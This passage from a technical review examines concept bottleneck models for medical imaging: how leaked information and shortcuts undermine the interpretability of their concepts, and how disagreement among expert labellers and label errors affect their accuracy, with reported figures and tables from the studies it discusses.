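Evidence is scarcest where the outcome is least directly related to the concepts. Most papers in Knab and colleagues' survey deal only with images, and few study medical records. Pathology has a rich vocabulary, but a single digitised slide can contain billions of pixels. Borra and colleagues list scarce labels, disagreement between readers and variation in stains among the field's main obstacles. Even in better-studied fields, most comparisons between a strict bottleneck and an end-to-end network use a few hundred to a few thousand images.

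The gaps in the table come from different measures and datasets, so only large differences between rows are meaningful. Neither the knee pain study nor the hospital infection study trained a concept bottleneck, so their figures compare experts' knowledge with a model that could use more information.

| Field and outcome | What is missing | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Knee x-rays, grade | Signs that separate the two lowest grades | None; the best bottlenecks' error was about 5% smaller |
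| Breast ultrasound, cancer | Exact probabilities linking signs to cancer, and large labelled collections | 0.005 in AUC; 0.4 points of accuracy in a second study |
| Lung nodules, radiologists' rating of malignancy | Biopsy results, and answers for ambiguous nodules | 0.5 points of accuracy |
| Skin lesions, diagnosis | Enough labelled examples of subtle signs | From 0.9 points in the bottleneck's favour to 18 points against it |
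| Chest x-rays, disease | Expert labels made from the images, and findings distinct from the diagnosis | About 4 points without expert labels; no fair comparison with them |
| Birds, species | Reliable detection of the listed features | 2 to 7 points of accuracy |
| Knee x-rays, pain | Signs that nobody named, or that nobody scored in mild cases | Grade explains 10% of the variation, network 16% |
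| Health records, *C. difficile* infection | Many of the factors that predict infection | 0.17 in AUC |

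## Whether a learned concept means what its name says

A concept bottleneck can predict well even if its concepts don't mean what their names suggest. Training does not guarantee that the number a model labels "bone spur" depends on whether the knee has a bone spur, though a radiologist reading the output will assume it does. The number may also carry information about other signs or about the diagnosis, and in some models it is almost unrelated to the concept it is named for.

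### How two decimals can reveal a diagnosis

Suppose a network has to distinguish two equally common joint diseases that both cause bone spurs. Its only concept is "bone spur", and every patient in the data has one. Knowing that a patient has a bone spur doesn't help with the diagnosis, so a bottleneck that used nothing else would be right half the time.

Now suppose the x-rays also differ between the two diseases in some way that nobody has named. The first part of the network, g, can detect this difference and output 0.81 for patients with the first disease and 0.89 for patients with the second. A radiologist would read both numbers as "bone spur present". The second part, f, can then get every diagnosis right by checking whether the number is above 0.85.

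Joint training favors this arrangement. A common penalty for a yes-or-no concept is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. If g outputs 0.85 for everyone, the average penalty is 0.1625. If it outputs 0.81 for half of them and 0.89 for the other half, the average is 0.1636. Using two values therefore raises the concept penalty by only 0.0011, but lets the network cut the same kind of penalty on the diagnosis from 0.69 to nearly zero.

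When the radiologist uses the model as intended and confirms the bone spur by entering 1, f predicts the second disease for every patient, because 1 is above 0.85. Accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent even though every value she entered was correct.

We can measure this leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c)

which is how much the predicted concepts ĉ reveal about the outcome y to someone who already knows the true concepts c. In the example it is one bit. Because g computes ĉ from the image x, the predicted concepts cannot contain more than the image does:

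I(y; ĉ | c) ≤ I(y; x | c)

The right-hand side is zero when the concept set is complete. When it is incomplete, a strict bottleneck can pass the extra information in the image to f only through a concept value named for something else, and training for accuracy encourages this.

A complete set prevents leakage by this measure, but individual concepts can still leak. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms. In task leakage, a concept's predicted value carries more information about the outcome than its true value does, so I(ĉ_i; y) > I(c_i; y). In inter-concept leakage, the predicted value carries more information about a different concept than the true value does, so I(ĉ_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j). For example, the predicted value for bone spurs might partly encode a narrowed joint space. A doctor reading the weight on "bone spur" would then overestimate how much spurs matter.

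### Concepts that never occur

Leakage can also occur without joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to recognise two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then froze it and trained a second network to predict from those two probabilities whether the digit was odd. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". Half the digits were odd, so the second network should have been right 50 per cent of the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

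The first network had never been trained to tell odd digits from even ones, but its probabilities still varied with the shape of the digit, because some digits look more like a 4 than others. The scores for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone distinguished odd from even with 86 per cent accuracy. Even randomly defined concepts with no meaning leaked information in this way, and leakage grew with the number of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore warn that even if a predicted probability of "increased tremors" is a good indicator of Parkinson's disease, tremors and Parkinson's may not be strongly related in the data.

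A second experiment compared complete and incomplete concept sets. The outcome was whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and each concept was whether one of those numbers was positive. With true labels for only two of the concepts, the best possible AUC is 0.875, because the outcome is equally likely to be true or false when those two disagree. A jointly trained bottleneck with only those two concepts scored 0.999. Each of its two concept outputs also predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three concepts were unrelated in the data.

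Labelling all three concepts reduced leakage, but each number still predicted the other two concepts with an AUC above 0.6. Adding a spare, unlabelled number to the incomplete model did not solve the problem, because that number did not reliably capture the missing concept and sometimes contained information about the labelled ones. Forcing the concepts to be uncorrelated also failed in a separate test, since uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

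Leakage can be a useful warning. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if a model predicts much better from concept probabilities than from yes-or-no values, its concepts may be irrelevant or too coarse, and experts should revise them.

### Passing on only yes or no

The obvious remedy is to stop passing on probabilities. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared "soft" bottlenecks, which pass on probabilities, with "hard" ones, which pass on only yes or no. In a hard bottleneck, f trains on the true concept labels. To make a prediction, a program draws many sets of yes-or-no values according to the predicted probabilities and averages f's answers. Because f never trains on probabilities, it can't learn to extract a diagnosis from them.

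Hard bottlenecks are usually less accurate, and Havasi and colleagues identify two reasons. The first is that some concepts are missing, so they add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no values. The second is that the network predicts each concept separately. When it is unclear whether an animal has fur or scales, the network gives each a probability of 0.5, and a quarter of the draws include both. They therefore predict the concepts in sequence, each based partly on those already drawn, so that once a draw includes fur, it is very unlikely to include scales.

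They tested these models on the bird photographs and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital task was to predict an early-warning score from 0 to 15 using 22 concepts, which the researchers defined themselves from the patients' vital signs. For example, "mild fever" adds one point to the score, and "severe hypotension" (very low blood pressure) adds three. In the table, a case counts as correct for concepts only if the model got every concept right, and λ is the weight on concept errors in joint training. All figures are percentages.

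| Model | Hospital: concepts | Hospital: score | Birds: concepts | Birds: species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 38.7 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, concepts in sequence | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The third row is the clearest sign of leakage. With λ = 0.01, the weight that Koh and colleagues had chosen for birds, the model got all the concepts right in one photograph in a thousand but identified the species in 82 per cent. Correcting the concepts made the predictions of jointly trained models worse, as in the bone spur example, but improved those of the hard models. Both concept sets were complete, so the leaked information must have made up for concepts that the network had predicted badly rather than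 for missing ones.

On bird concepts, the hard model scored 68.0 and the soft one 48.1. Leakage can't explain this gap, because with independent training g never learns anything about the species. A more likely reason is that the hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60. On the hospital records, where both trained for 20 passes, their concept scores were identical.

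Havasi and colleagues then withheld some of the concepts. The side channel raised the hard model's accuracy to that of the leaky one, and corrections still worked. To estimate how much the concepts leave out, they proposed a completeness score, I(y; c) / I(y; c, x). If the concepts provide 1.5 bits of information about the outcome, and the concepts and image together provide 2 bits, the score is 0.75.

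Restricting concepts to hard yes-or-no values may not fully solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a lot about the digits. Each value carries at most one bit, but many together can carry much more.

### Switching off the side channel

The completeness score measures how much information the concepts contain, not whether the model uses them. A side channel could copy everything in the concepts into unnamed numbers, and f could use only those. The score would be a perfect 1, but a doctor would learn nothing from the concepts about how the model reached its answer.

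Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure the model's reliance directly. They make each prediction twice, once normally and once with the side channel switched off, which means replacing its values with ones that are the same for every patient, such as the average over the training data. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of cases in which the prediction stays the same:

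SIS = (number of unchanged predictions) / (number of cases)

If 600 of 1,000 x-rays get the same diagnosis both ways, the score is 60 per cent. The paper gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 58 to 62 per cent for this example, which is too narrow. In its own formula, the probability of an error of at least ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives ε = 0.043, so the interval should run from about 56 to 64 per cent.

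The score also needs a baseline. If a diagnosis is yes or no and both answers are equally common, two unrelated sets of predictions would agree half the time, so a score of 60 per cent would mean that the model depends heavily on its side channel.

Debot and Marra also use the comparison in training, by adding a penalty:

β × D(prediction with the side channel, prediction without it)

Here D measures how far apart the two sets of predicted probabilities are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model gives severe arthritis a probability of 0.9 with the side channel and 0.6 without it, one common choice of D equals 0.3.

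They tested several designs on photographs of celebrities and on pairs of handwritten digits that the models had to add. Models trained only for accuracy relied substantially on their side channels, even for the digits, where the concepts are sufficient and some of the models were flexible enough to add them without a side channel. With the penalty, those flexible models stayed accurate and stopped using the side channel. On the celebrity photographs, the accuracy of a model with a linear f fell only from 84.94 to 84.75 per cent. For the outcome "young", its largest weights moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair. Corrections also became more effective.

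The penalty works less well when f is simple. Suppose a disease is present when a patient has exactly one of two signs. A linear f can't express this rule because it only adds up points for each sign. A side channel can help by supplying "first sign only" and "second sign only" as extra inputs, even though the two signs already determine the answer. A doctor may therefore have to choose between an f whose weights she can read and a model that uses only named concepts.

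The score also can't detect information hidden in the decimals of a named concept's value, because it compares predictions with and without the side channel. Debot and Marra avoided this problem by rounding every concept to yes or no.

### Can leakage be harmless?

All this research treats leakage as a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the concept set is incomplete, as it usually is, researchers should try to control leakage instead of eliminating it, because a model without leakage can't use what the experts left out. Such a model will be less accurate, and people are unlikely to accept a large loss of accuracy in return for a cleaner explanation.

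The argument rests on a definition of benign leakage. Divide the model's representation of each concept into a part that a correction replaces, c̄_i, and a remainder that a correction leaves alone, r_i. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

I(y; c̄_i | r_i, ĉ_−i) ≈ I(y; c_i | c_−i)

The subscript −i means every concept except i. Under the first condition, the remainders contain all the useful information in the image that the concepts lack. Under the second, the replaceable part contributes as much to the prediction as the true concept would. The bone spur example fails because the extra information is in the number that the radiologist overwrites.

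To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training error. Like the one in Marcou and colleagues' residual model, it penalises wrong outcomes after every concept has been corrected:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x, with every concept corrected)), y)

In our example, 0.81 and 0.89 would both become 1, so half the diagnoses would be wrong and the penalty would be large. The network can reduce the penalty only by storing the extra information somewhere that corrections don't affect.

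The paper proves that this works for the first condition. If f is flexible enough, the lowest error it can reach after all corrections is H(y | c, r), the uncertainty about y that remains given the concepts and the remainder. This equals H(y | c) − I(y; r | c). Training can't change H(y | c), so reducing the error must increase I(y; r | c). The proof assumes that a correction affects only its intended concept, which is close to what the second condition requires. The paper only hypothesizes that networks will tend to learn to meet the second condition because that is the simplest solution.

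The experiments used bird photographs and 22 of the 112 concepts. A strict bottleneck identified 47.6 per cent of the birds, and a model with 500 extra unnamed numbers, trained with the new term, identified 73.3 per cent. Both models recognised the 22 concepts equally well (AUC 0.94). The model with extra numbers also responded well to corrections, unlike similar models trained without the term.

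Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights that the strict and leaky models used for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five. Two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, and without the new term the overlap was only 2.0. He asks why the leaky model shouldn't count as interpretable if the strict one does.

One answer is that the largest weights are a poor guide to the combined effect of 500 small ones. The two models' accuracies differed by almost 26 points, so they must have given different answers for at least a quarter of the photographs. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still get much of its information from the side channel. Measuring this model's Sidechannel Independence Score would show how much it relies on that channel.

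The accuracy gap may also be a weaker argument for allowing leakage than it seems. In Marcou and colleagues' very similar test, most of the strict bottleneck's errors came from mispredicting the 22 concepts it had. Some of those concepts may not be visible in a given photograph, but better concept prediction of the kind Havasi and colleagues developed might recover part of the lost accuracy without leakage.

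Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when concepts are missing, no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions. This seems wrong for a hard bottleneck. Because f receives only the concepts, they fully explain the prediction, even if they don't fully explain the disease.

The most serious objection is that the quantity the new term maximises, I(y; r | c), does not distinguish an unknown concept from a shortcut, such as a trace left by the scanner. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that this concern is legitimate and does not try to refute it, on the grounds that shortcuts affect neural networks in general. But a hard bottleneck limits how much a shortcut can affect the predicted outcome, and a model designed to let extra information through loosens that limit.

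Both sides want to keep extra information out of the numbers that doctors correct, though Espinosa Zarlenga counts a side channel as a form of leakage and Havasi and colleagues present one as a cure for it. Espinosa Zarlenga has shown that leakage need not make corrections useless, but not that a doctor can rely on the concepts to understand the prediction or that the extra information is medical.

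### Correct answers from the wrong concepts

Leakage adds to a concept's meaning, but a network can also learn a different meaning altogether. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, trained a network to tell whether the sum of two handwritten digits was odd. They built in the correct rule for getting from the digits to the answer but did not label the digits. The network's F1 score was 0.99 for the answer and only 0.43 for the digits.

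The rule was correct, but it didn't determine what the concepts meant. A network that reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 always gets the answer right, because this never changes whether the sum is odd. When the task was to give the sum itself, the same method scored 0.98 for the answer and 0.99 for the digits, because only the correct digits produce the correct sums.

Medical rules can have the same weakness. In dermatology's seven-point checklist, a blue-white veil and atypical blood vessels are worth two points each. A network that learns from diagnoses alone, with the checklist built in as a fixed rule, could swap the two signs without changing any patient's total. Its diagnoses would not change, but it would name the wrong sign in every patient who had only one of the two.

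Labelling every concept on every case prevents this, but f may still learn the wrong rule. To test this, Bortolotti and colleagues trained on data without any pairs that had an even digit first and an odd digit second. The table gives F1 scores for the answer. "Rule training" means also training f to predict the answer from the true digits.

| Digit labels | Rule training | Familiar kinds of pair | Missing kind of pair |
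|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All | No | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Only the model with both kinds of supervision could handle the missing pairs. In medicine, two signs might almost always occur together in the training patients. A network could then base its diagnosis on either one, and it would fail for patients who had only the other.

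These results are a good reason not to treat correct rules and accurate diagnoses as proof that a network's concepts are right. However, they come from puzzles with digits, and even a few concept labels should make a network less likely to learn the wrong concepts. Several popular techniques for improving concepts without labels, such as requiring the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts, did not make the concepts more accurate.

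### Bottlenecks that restrict nothing

In some recent models, the concepts barely affect the answer. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, examine designs that calculate concepts from an existing network's features with one linear layer, W_c, and the outcome from the concepts with another, W_f. Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free method is among them. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one:

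W_f (W_c a) = (W_f W_c) a = W a

Suppose the list of features, a, has two entries, a₁ and a₂, and the best prediction is 3a₁ + a₂. If the first "concept" is a₁ + a₂ and the second is a₁ − a₂, then f can recover the best prediction exactly, as twice the first plus the second. It could do the same with almost any other pair of combinations, whatever the concepts are named.

Tapli and colleagues replaced the models' concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law. The models still classified more than 85 per cent of everyday photographs correctly. Any developer can easily run this check, and a model that stays accurate with nonsense concepts should not be used to explain a diagnosis.

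Their remedy is to calculate the concepts with two layers, separated by a step that sets negative values to zero. The layers then no longer collapse into one, and accuracy depends more on which concepts the model has. However, this can't completely prevent leakage, because Mahinpei and colleagues' networks included the same step and their concepts still leaked.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

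Real medical images are poorly suited to testing whether leakage can be harmless, because nobody knows exactly which concepts are missing. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks and found that 72 used the bird photographs, which have noisy and missing labels. They built artificial datasets to avoid these problems. In one, a model must sort pictures of 7,680 cartoon robots into two types. Each robot has nine body parts that vary, such as a head that is square or round, and the researchers choose the rule that links these parts to the type. They can also leave some parts out of the model's concept set, add errors to the labels or blur the pictures.

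This makes it possible to test both sides' claims at once. A researcher could hide two body parts that matter, to act as the unknown concepts, and give most robots of one type the same colour scheme in the training pictures only, to act as the shortcut. She would train a hard bottleneck, a leaky model with Espinosa Zarlenga's term and a third model with Debot and Marra's penalty, and test them on robots whose colours do not depend on their type. Skirzyński and colleagues' known rule would let her calculate the best accuracy possible from the listed concepts alone, so any accuracy above that must come from information elsewhere in the picture.

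If Espinosa Zarlenga is right, the leaky model should beat the hard bottleneck on the recoloured robots, both before and after corrections, and its unnamed numbers should track the hidden body parts. If those numbers track the colour instead and the leaky model loses its advantage, the case for removing leakage is much stronger. The researcher should also show people each model's concepts and ask them to predict its answers, because a model could pass the first test and still be impossible to follow.

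Researchers could run a similar experiment on knee x-rays by withholding the labels for joint space narrowing and adding a faint artificial mark to most of the training images that show severe arthritis. They would then know both the missing sign and the shortcut, and could test which of the two the network had learned.

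## How reliable expert labels are

A network learns what "spiculated margin" means from cases that people labelled that way. If two radiologists would label the cases differently, what the network learns depends on which of them labelled the cases. Researchers can measure how often radiologists disagree by giving the same images to several of them.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two readers give the same answer. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) calculated it for 86,287 women at their first breast screening in England. Two readers independently decided whether to recall each woman for more tests.

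| | Second reader: recall | Second reader: no recall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: recall | 5,179 | 3,076 | 8,255 |
| First reader: no recall | 2,466 | 75,566 | 78,032 |
| Total | 7,645 | 78,642 | 86,287 |

The readers agreed on 93.6 per cent of the women, but they would have agreed on most of them without looking at the mammograms, because both recalled so few. The first reader recalled 9.6 per cent and the second 8.9 per cent. If they had picked these women at random, they would both have recalled the same 0.85 per cent of all women and both cleared the same 82.4 per cent, so they would have agreed on about 83 per cent by chance.

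Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the screening readers, κ is (0.936 − 0.833) / (1 − 0.833), or 0.62. By a common convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two readers.

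Kappa (κ) can mislead when a finding is rare. Among women whose cancer was found at this screening or by the next one, the readers agreed 89.8 per cent of the time and κ was 0.79. Among the other women they agreed more often, 93.6 per cent of the time, but κ was only 0.59, because the agreement expected by chance was 84 per cent instead of 52. Quinn and colleagues advise against using κ to compare groups that differ in how common a finding is.

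In *Comparison of medical image interpretation time between conventional and automated methods*, one reader described 23 of 24 breast lesions as parallel to the skin, and the other described all 24 that way. They agreed on 96 per cent of the lesions, yet kappa is 0. The paper reports 0.83, which is impossible with those counts. A low kappa for a rare sign is therefore a reason to check the raw counts before blaming the readers.

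### Agreement on the signs that models learn

In *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon*, Elverici, Zengin and colleagues (2013) asked two experienced radiologists to describe 245 breast lesions on ultrasound using BI-RADS terms, and also collected the results of five earlier studies.

| Sign | κ, two radiologists | Range across all six studies |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 0.66 | 0.56–0.72 |
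| Lesion boundary | 0.56 | 0.36–0.69 |
| Appearance of the tissue behind the lesion | 0.54 | 0.38–0.54 |
| Shape | 0.45 | 0.42–0.66 |
| Brightness pattern | 0.41 | 0.25–0.58 |
| Margin | 0.33 | 0.32–0.67 |

The lesions averaged less than a centimetre across and the radiologists saw only still images, so they might agree more in a clinic. But the low agreement on margins is worrying, because a mass's margin is one of the most important signs of cancer.

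Agreement on skin lesions is no better. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022), five observers examined 200 images, about half of them melanomas. For the signs on the seven-point checklist, which many skin models learn as concepts, κ ranged from 0.35 for a blue-white veil to 0.47 for regression. It was 0.38 for irregular globules and 0.42 for an atypical pigment network, two signs that Nahiduzzaman and colleagues' model also detected badly. Some of a model's apparent failures to detect a sign may come from disagreement over the labels used to train and test it.

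Readers agree best on things they can measure. In *Differential Diagnosis of Parotid Tumors on Ultrasound* (2026), six examiners described salivary gland tumours, and their agreement (κ) was 0.77 for size but 0.27 for brightness.

The knee data have no comparable figure for bone spurs or sclerosis, because only one reader scored them. For lung nodules, turning the radiologists' scores into yes-or-no labels hides how far they disagreed. Suppose four radiologists score a nodule's spiculation as 2, 2, 3 and 5. The median is 2.5, so with a threshold of 3 the sign is labelled absent. Changing one of the 2s to a 3 would raise the median to 3 and change the label to present.

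### When the word is the problem

The two radiologists in Elverici and colleagues' study described every lesion again two months later. For margins, κ between the first and second readings was 0.71 for one radiologist and 0.83 for the other, compared with 0.33 between the two radiologists. If they had disagreed because of carelessness, each would have contradicted their own earlier readings about as often as they contradicted the other's. They seem to have had different but fairly stable ideas of what the words meant.

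Memory may explain part of this consistency. In *Observer Variability in BI-RADS Ultrasound Features and Its Influence on Computer-Aided Diagnosis* by Sultan, Bouzghar and colleagues (2015), one observer described 264 breast masses three times. Across all signs, κ between readings fell from 0.77 after one month to 0.66 after two and 0.56 after three.

The definition of a margin is still a likely cause of the disagreement. The radiologists had to choose one of five types, although a margin can be indistinct in one place and angular in another. Elverici and colleagues point to an earlier study that offered only two choices, circumscribed or not, and reached a κ of 0.67. They add that all four types of non-circumscribed margin are suspicious, so confusing one with another need not change the final assessment. Wang, Hou and Chen taught their ultrasound model the simpler concept, "not circumscribed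 margin", which should avoid much of the disagreement.

A term can also lack an agreed definition. In *An Interobserver Comparison of the Ultrasound Lexicon Classification of Thyroid Nodules*, the seemingly clear term "pure cyst" had a κ of only 0.29, which the paper attributes mainly to the lack of a standard definition. Definitions also change. According to *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?*, the 2025 edition adds the shape "lobulated", an oval with one or more indentations. A network trained on a hospital's old and new labels combined could learn to call the same mass oval in one image and lobulated in another.

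Knab and colleagues separate what a concept means from how a model detects it in data. More readers can help with detection, but if they define the concept differently, someone has to settle the definition first.

### Labels taken from written reports

Software, rather than radiologists, assigned the training labels for most images in the largest chest x-ray collections. In CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the software searches each radiology report for phrases that name a finding, checks the surrounding words for negation or doubt, and combines the mentions into one label for that finding. "No pleural effusion" becomes a negative label and "possible pneumonia" an uncertain one. If the report doesn't mention a finding, the label for that finding is unknown.

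Developers can then discard an "uncertain" label, count the finding as present or absent, or give it a value in between. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) tried different values on CheXpert and found that the choice made little difference in training, partly because only 5 per cent of the labels were uncertain. The choice mattered more when someone corrected the finished model. Entering a value above zero for an uncertain finding improved the predictions, because the model could then distinguish uncertain findings from absent ones.

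These labels can be wrong in two ways. The software can misread a sentence, which may be how Rafferty and colleagues' data came to link collapsed lungs with unremarkable x-rays. The report can also differ from the image. A radiologist writes it to answer another doctor's question, so she may leave out a finding everyone already knows about, or mention one she knows from an earlier scan. Software that read every report perfectly would still reproduce these differences, so developers can't validate the labels against the reports alone. They need a radiologist to read a sample of the x-rays afresh.

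### What wrong labels do to a model

Small error rates add up when a model uses many concepts. If each of ten concepts is right 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right in 35 per cent of cases (0.9¹⁰). Agreement between radiologists falls in a similar way. In *Histological Patterns and Mammographic Presentation of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma*, two radiologists described 141 breast cancers and agreed on individual features in 45 to 95 per cent of cases, but on the whole description in only 23 per cent.

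Assuming that errors are independent usually underestimates how often every concept is right, because errors cluster in difficult cases. Koh and colleagues' bird models had a concept error rate of 3.4 per cent. If those errors were independent, only about 2 per cent of photographs would have all 112 concepts right, but a similar model in Havasi and colleagues' tests achieved this for 48 per cent.

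Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how label errors affect accuracy by flipping a random share of the yes-or-no concept labels in the bird training data and changing the same share of species labels. With the original labels, their independently trained bottleneck got 96.5 per cent of concepts and 74.3 per cent of species right. The table shows how accuracy changed as they added errors.

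| Labels changed | Independent: concepts | Independent: species | Joint: concepts | Joint: species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.8 | 57.7 | 85.9 | 75.2 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 50.3 | 78.4 | 69.2 |
| 30% | 89.1 | 23.3 | 67.6 | 59.8 |
| 40% | 85.4 | 4.0 | 57.3 | 50.1 |

With 40 per cent of labels changed, the independent model still got 85 per cent of concepts right but could hardly identify any birds. About a quarter of the concepts accounted for most of the loss in accuracy, and the model got these right only 40 per cent of the time. For 189 of the 200 species, these concepts included the five most important for recognising that species. Replacing every predicted concept with its true value raised species accuracy only to 53 per cent, because the second half of the model had also learned from wrong labels.

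Rare concepts are especially vulnerable to this kind of error. Suppose a concept appears in 100 of the 5,994 training photographs. Flipping 10 per cent of the labels leaves 90 correct "yes" labels and adds 589 false ones. Doctors seldom make mistakes this way, since a radiologist who misses one faint bone spur in ten will not also report spurs in one healthy knee in ten. The experiment therefore probably overstates the harm the same number of errors would do in a hospital, though Park and colleagues found similar losses when they confined the errors to related concepts, such as wing colours.

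The jointly trained model kept much more of its accuracy on species, but at 40 per cent it got only 57 per cent of the concepts right, not far above guessing. It must have been relying on leakage to predict the species.

Wrong outcome labels did much less harm than wrong concept labels. Skirzyński and colleagues found that a bottleneck can protect a model against wrong outcome labels. They trained models to tell whether puzzle boards of handwritten digits obeyed a rule, and flipped up to 30 per cent of the outcome labels in the training data. The end-to-end network lost about 20 points of accuracy and the bottleneck about five. A bottleneck with the correct rule built in lost no accuracy. A model trained on concept labels therefore depends less on accurate diagnoses in the training data, but more on accurate concept labels.

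### Consistent errors

Park and colleagues also had ChatGPT label the concepts for each bird species. Its labels matched the human ones only 21.8 per cent of the time on the researchers' measure of similarity, yet a model trained on them identified 68.5 per cent of birds, a loss of about six points. Random changes to 10 per cent of labels had lowered accuracy by almost 17 points. ChatGPT's errors probably did less harm because it gave every photograph of a species the same labels, so its mistakes were consistent and the model could learn to work with them.

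The original bird labels have the same property. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) found that these species-wide labels matched what people had marked on individual photographs only 82 to 84 per cent of the time. Often the bird's pose, or something in front of the bird, hid a feature typical of the species. Models trained on the supposedly clean species-wide labels still identify most birds.

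Sultan and colleagues' breast readings suggest that this happens in medicine too. Their observer's descriptions changed a lot between sessions, with κ as low as 0.15 for the lesion boundary. But when they retrained a simple statistical model on each set of descriptions, its AUC stayed between 0.772 and 0.817, with no statistically significant differences. The model could adjust its weights to the observer's habits in each session. It would lose that advantage if one radiologist supplied the training labels and another, with a different idea of "indistinct", corrected the concepts later.

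### Remedies and their measured gains

Adding readers helps most when their mistakes are independent. If three readers are each right 90 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 97.2 per cent of the time, and the chance that all ten concepts are labelled correctly rises from 35 to 75 per cent. A vote does not help when readers follow different definitions, because the more popular definition wins. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) describes a statistical model that uses information about the labellers' backgrounds to separate mistakes from systematic disagreement. In tests on synthetic data, the model recovered the true labels better than standard methods did. In medicine, it might show that radiologists from two training programmes use a word differently.

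Soft labels preserve disagreement between experts. If two of three readers see a bone spur, the network learns from a label of 0.67 instead of 1. This is sensible where the individual readers' votes are available, but the gains so far are modest, as the training results on CheXpert showed. Label smoothing is a cruder version that makes every label slightly less certain, even if no reader doubted it. In Park and colleagues' tests with 20 per cent of labels wrong, label smoothing gave 46.8 per cent accuracy on birds, compared with 50.4 per cent for sharpness-aware minimisation. The latter looks for network weights that keep the error low even after small changes to them, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual wrong labels.

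Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, change how training uses a label. They assume only that the recorded label is better than the network's own guess. Training draws a yes-or-no guess from the network's predicted probability and changes the prediction only if the guess differs from the label. If the network gives the recorded label probability p, the usual method pulls the prediction towards the label with strength 1 − p, and the new method does so with average strength (1 − p)².

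The paper proves that wrong labels distort training less under this rule, in absolute terms. But the rule also weakens the pull of correct labels, so the proof is less helpful than it sounds. When p is 0.9, the pull falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but when p is 0.1 it falls only from 0.9 to 0.81. A wrong label therefore keeps most of its pull when the network gives it a low probability. The experiments are better evidence. The people who labelled the birds had rated their own confidence, and Penaloza and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of the labels with the highest rating and up to 40 per cent of those with the lowest.

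The table compares these methods with a third remedy, in which a person corrects the five concepts the model is least sure about. The figures are percentages of birds identified. The first row uses the errors added by Penaloza and colleagues, while in the other rows 20 per cent of labels were changed at random.

| Remedy | Original labels: without | Original labels: with | Added errors: without | Added errors: with |
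|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-based training | 75.3 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 74.3 | 79.0 | 50.3 | 54.2 |
| Correcting the five least certain concepts | 74.3 | 81.8 | 50.3 | 71.2 |

The two training methods help about as much with the original labels as with the added errors, so they seem to improve bottleneck training in general and to repair little of the damage from wrong labels. Preference-based training looks more like a remedy for wrong labels in concept embedding models, where it added 5.3 points with the extra errors and only 0.7 without them. However, the standard model's results varied by about five points between runs.

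Corrections recovered far more, but choosing the right concepts was essential, since correcting five at random raised accuracy only to 56.2 per cent. The corrections also came from stored labels, so they were never mistaken. Even so, when 40 per cent of labels were wrong, ten corrections raised accuracy only from 4.0 to 10.7 per cent. Another option is to change how the model uses its concepts. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) compares all the predicted concepts with the typical pattern for each class. This was more robust to wrong concept values than a weighted sum, in which one heavily weighted mistake can decide the answer.

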